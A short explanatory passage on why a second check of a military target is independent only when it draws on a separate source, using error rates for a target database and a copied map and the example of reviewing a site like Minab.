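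A second check on a target is independent only if it uses a different source. If a target database is out of date for 5% of sites and a separately compiled map for 10%, and the errors are unrelated, both will be out of date for only 0.5% of sites. If the mapmakers copied the database, that figure rises to 5%, however many machines and officers compare the two. A reviewer of a site like Minab would therefore gain more from looking at a new satellite image before reading the label than from asking a second program to summarise the same file.
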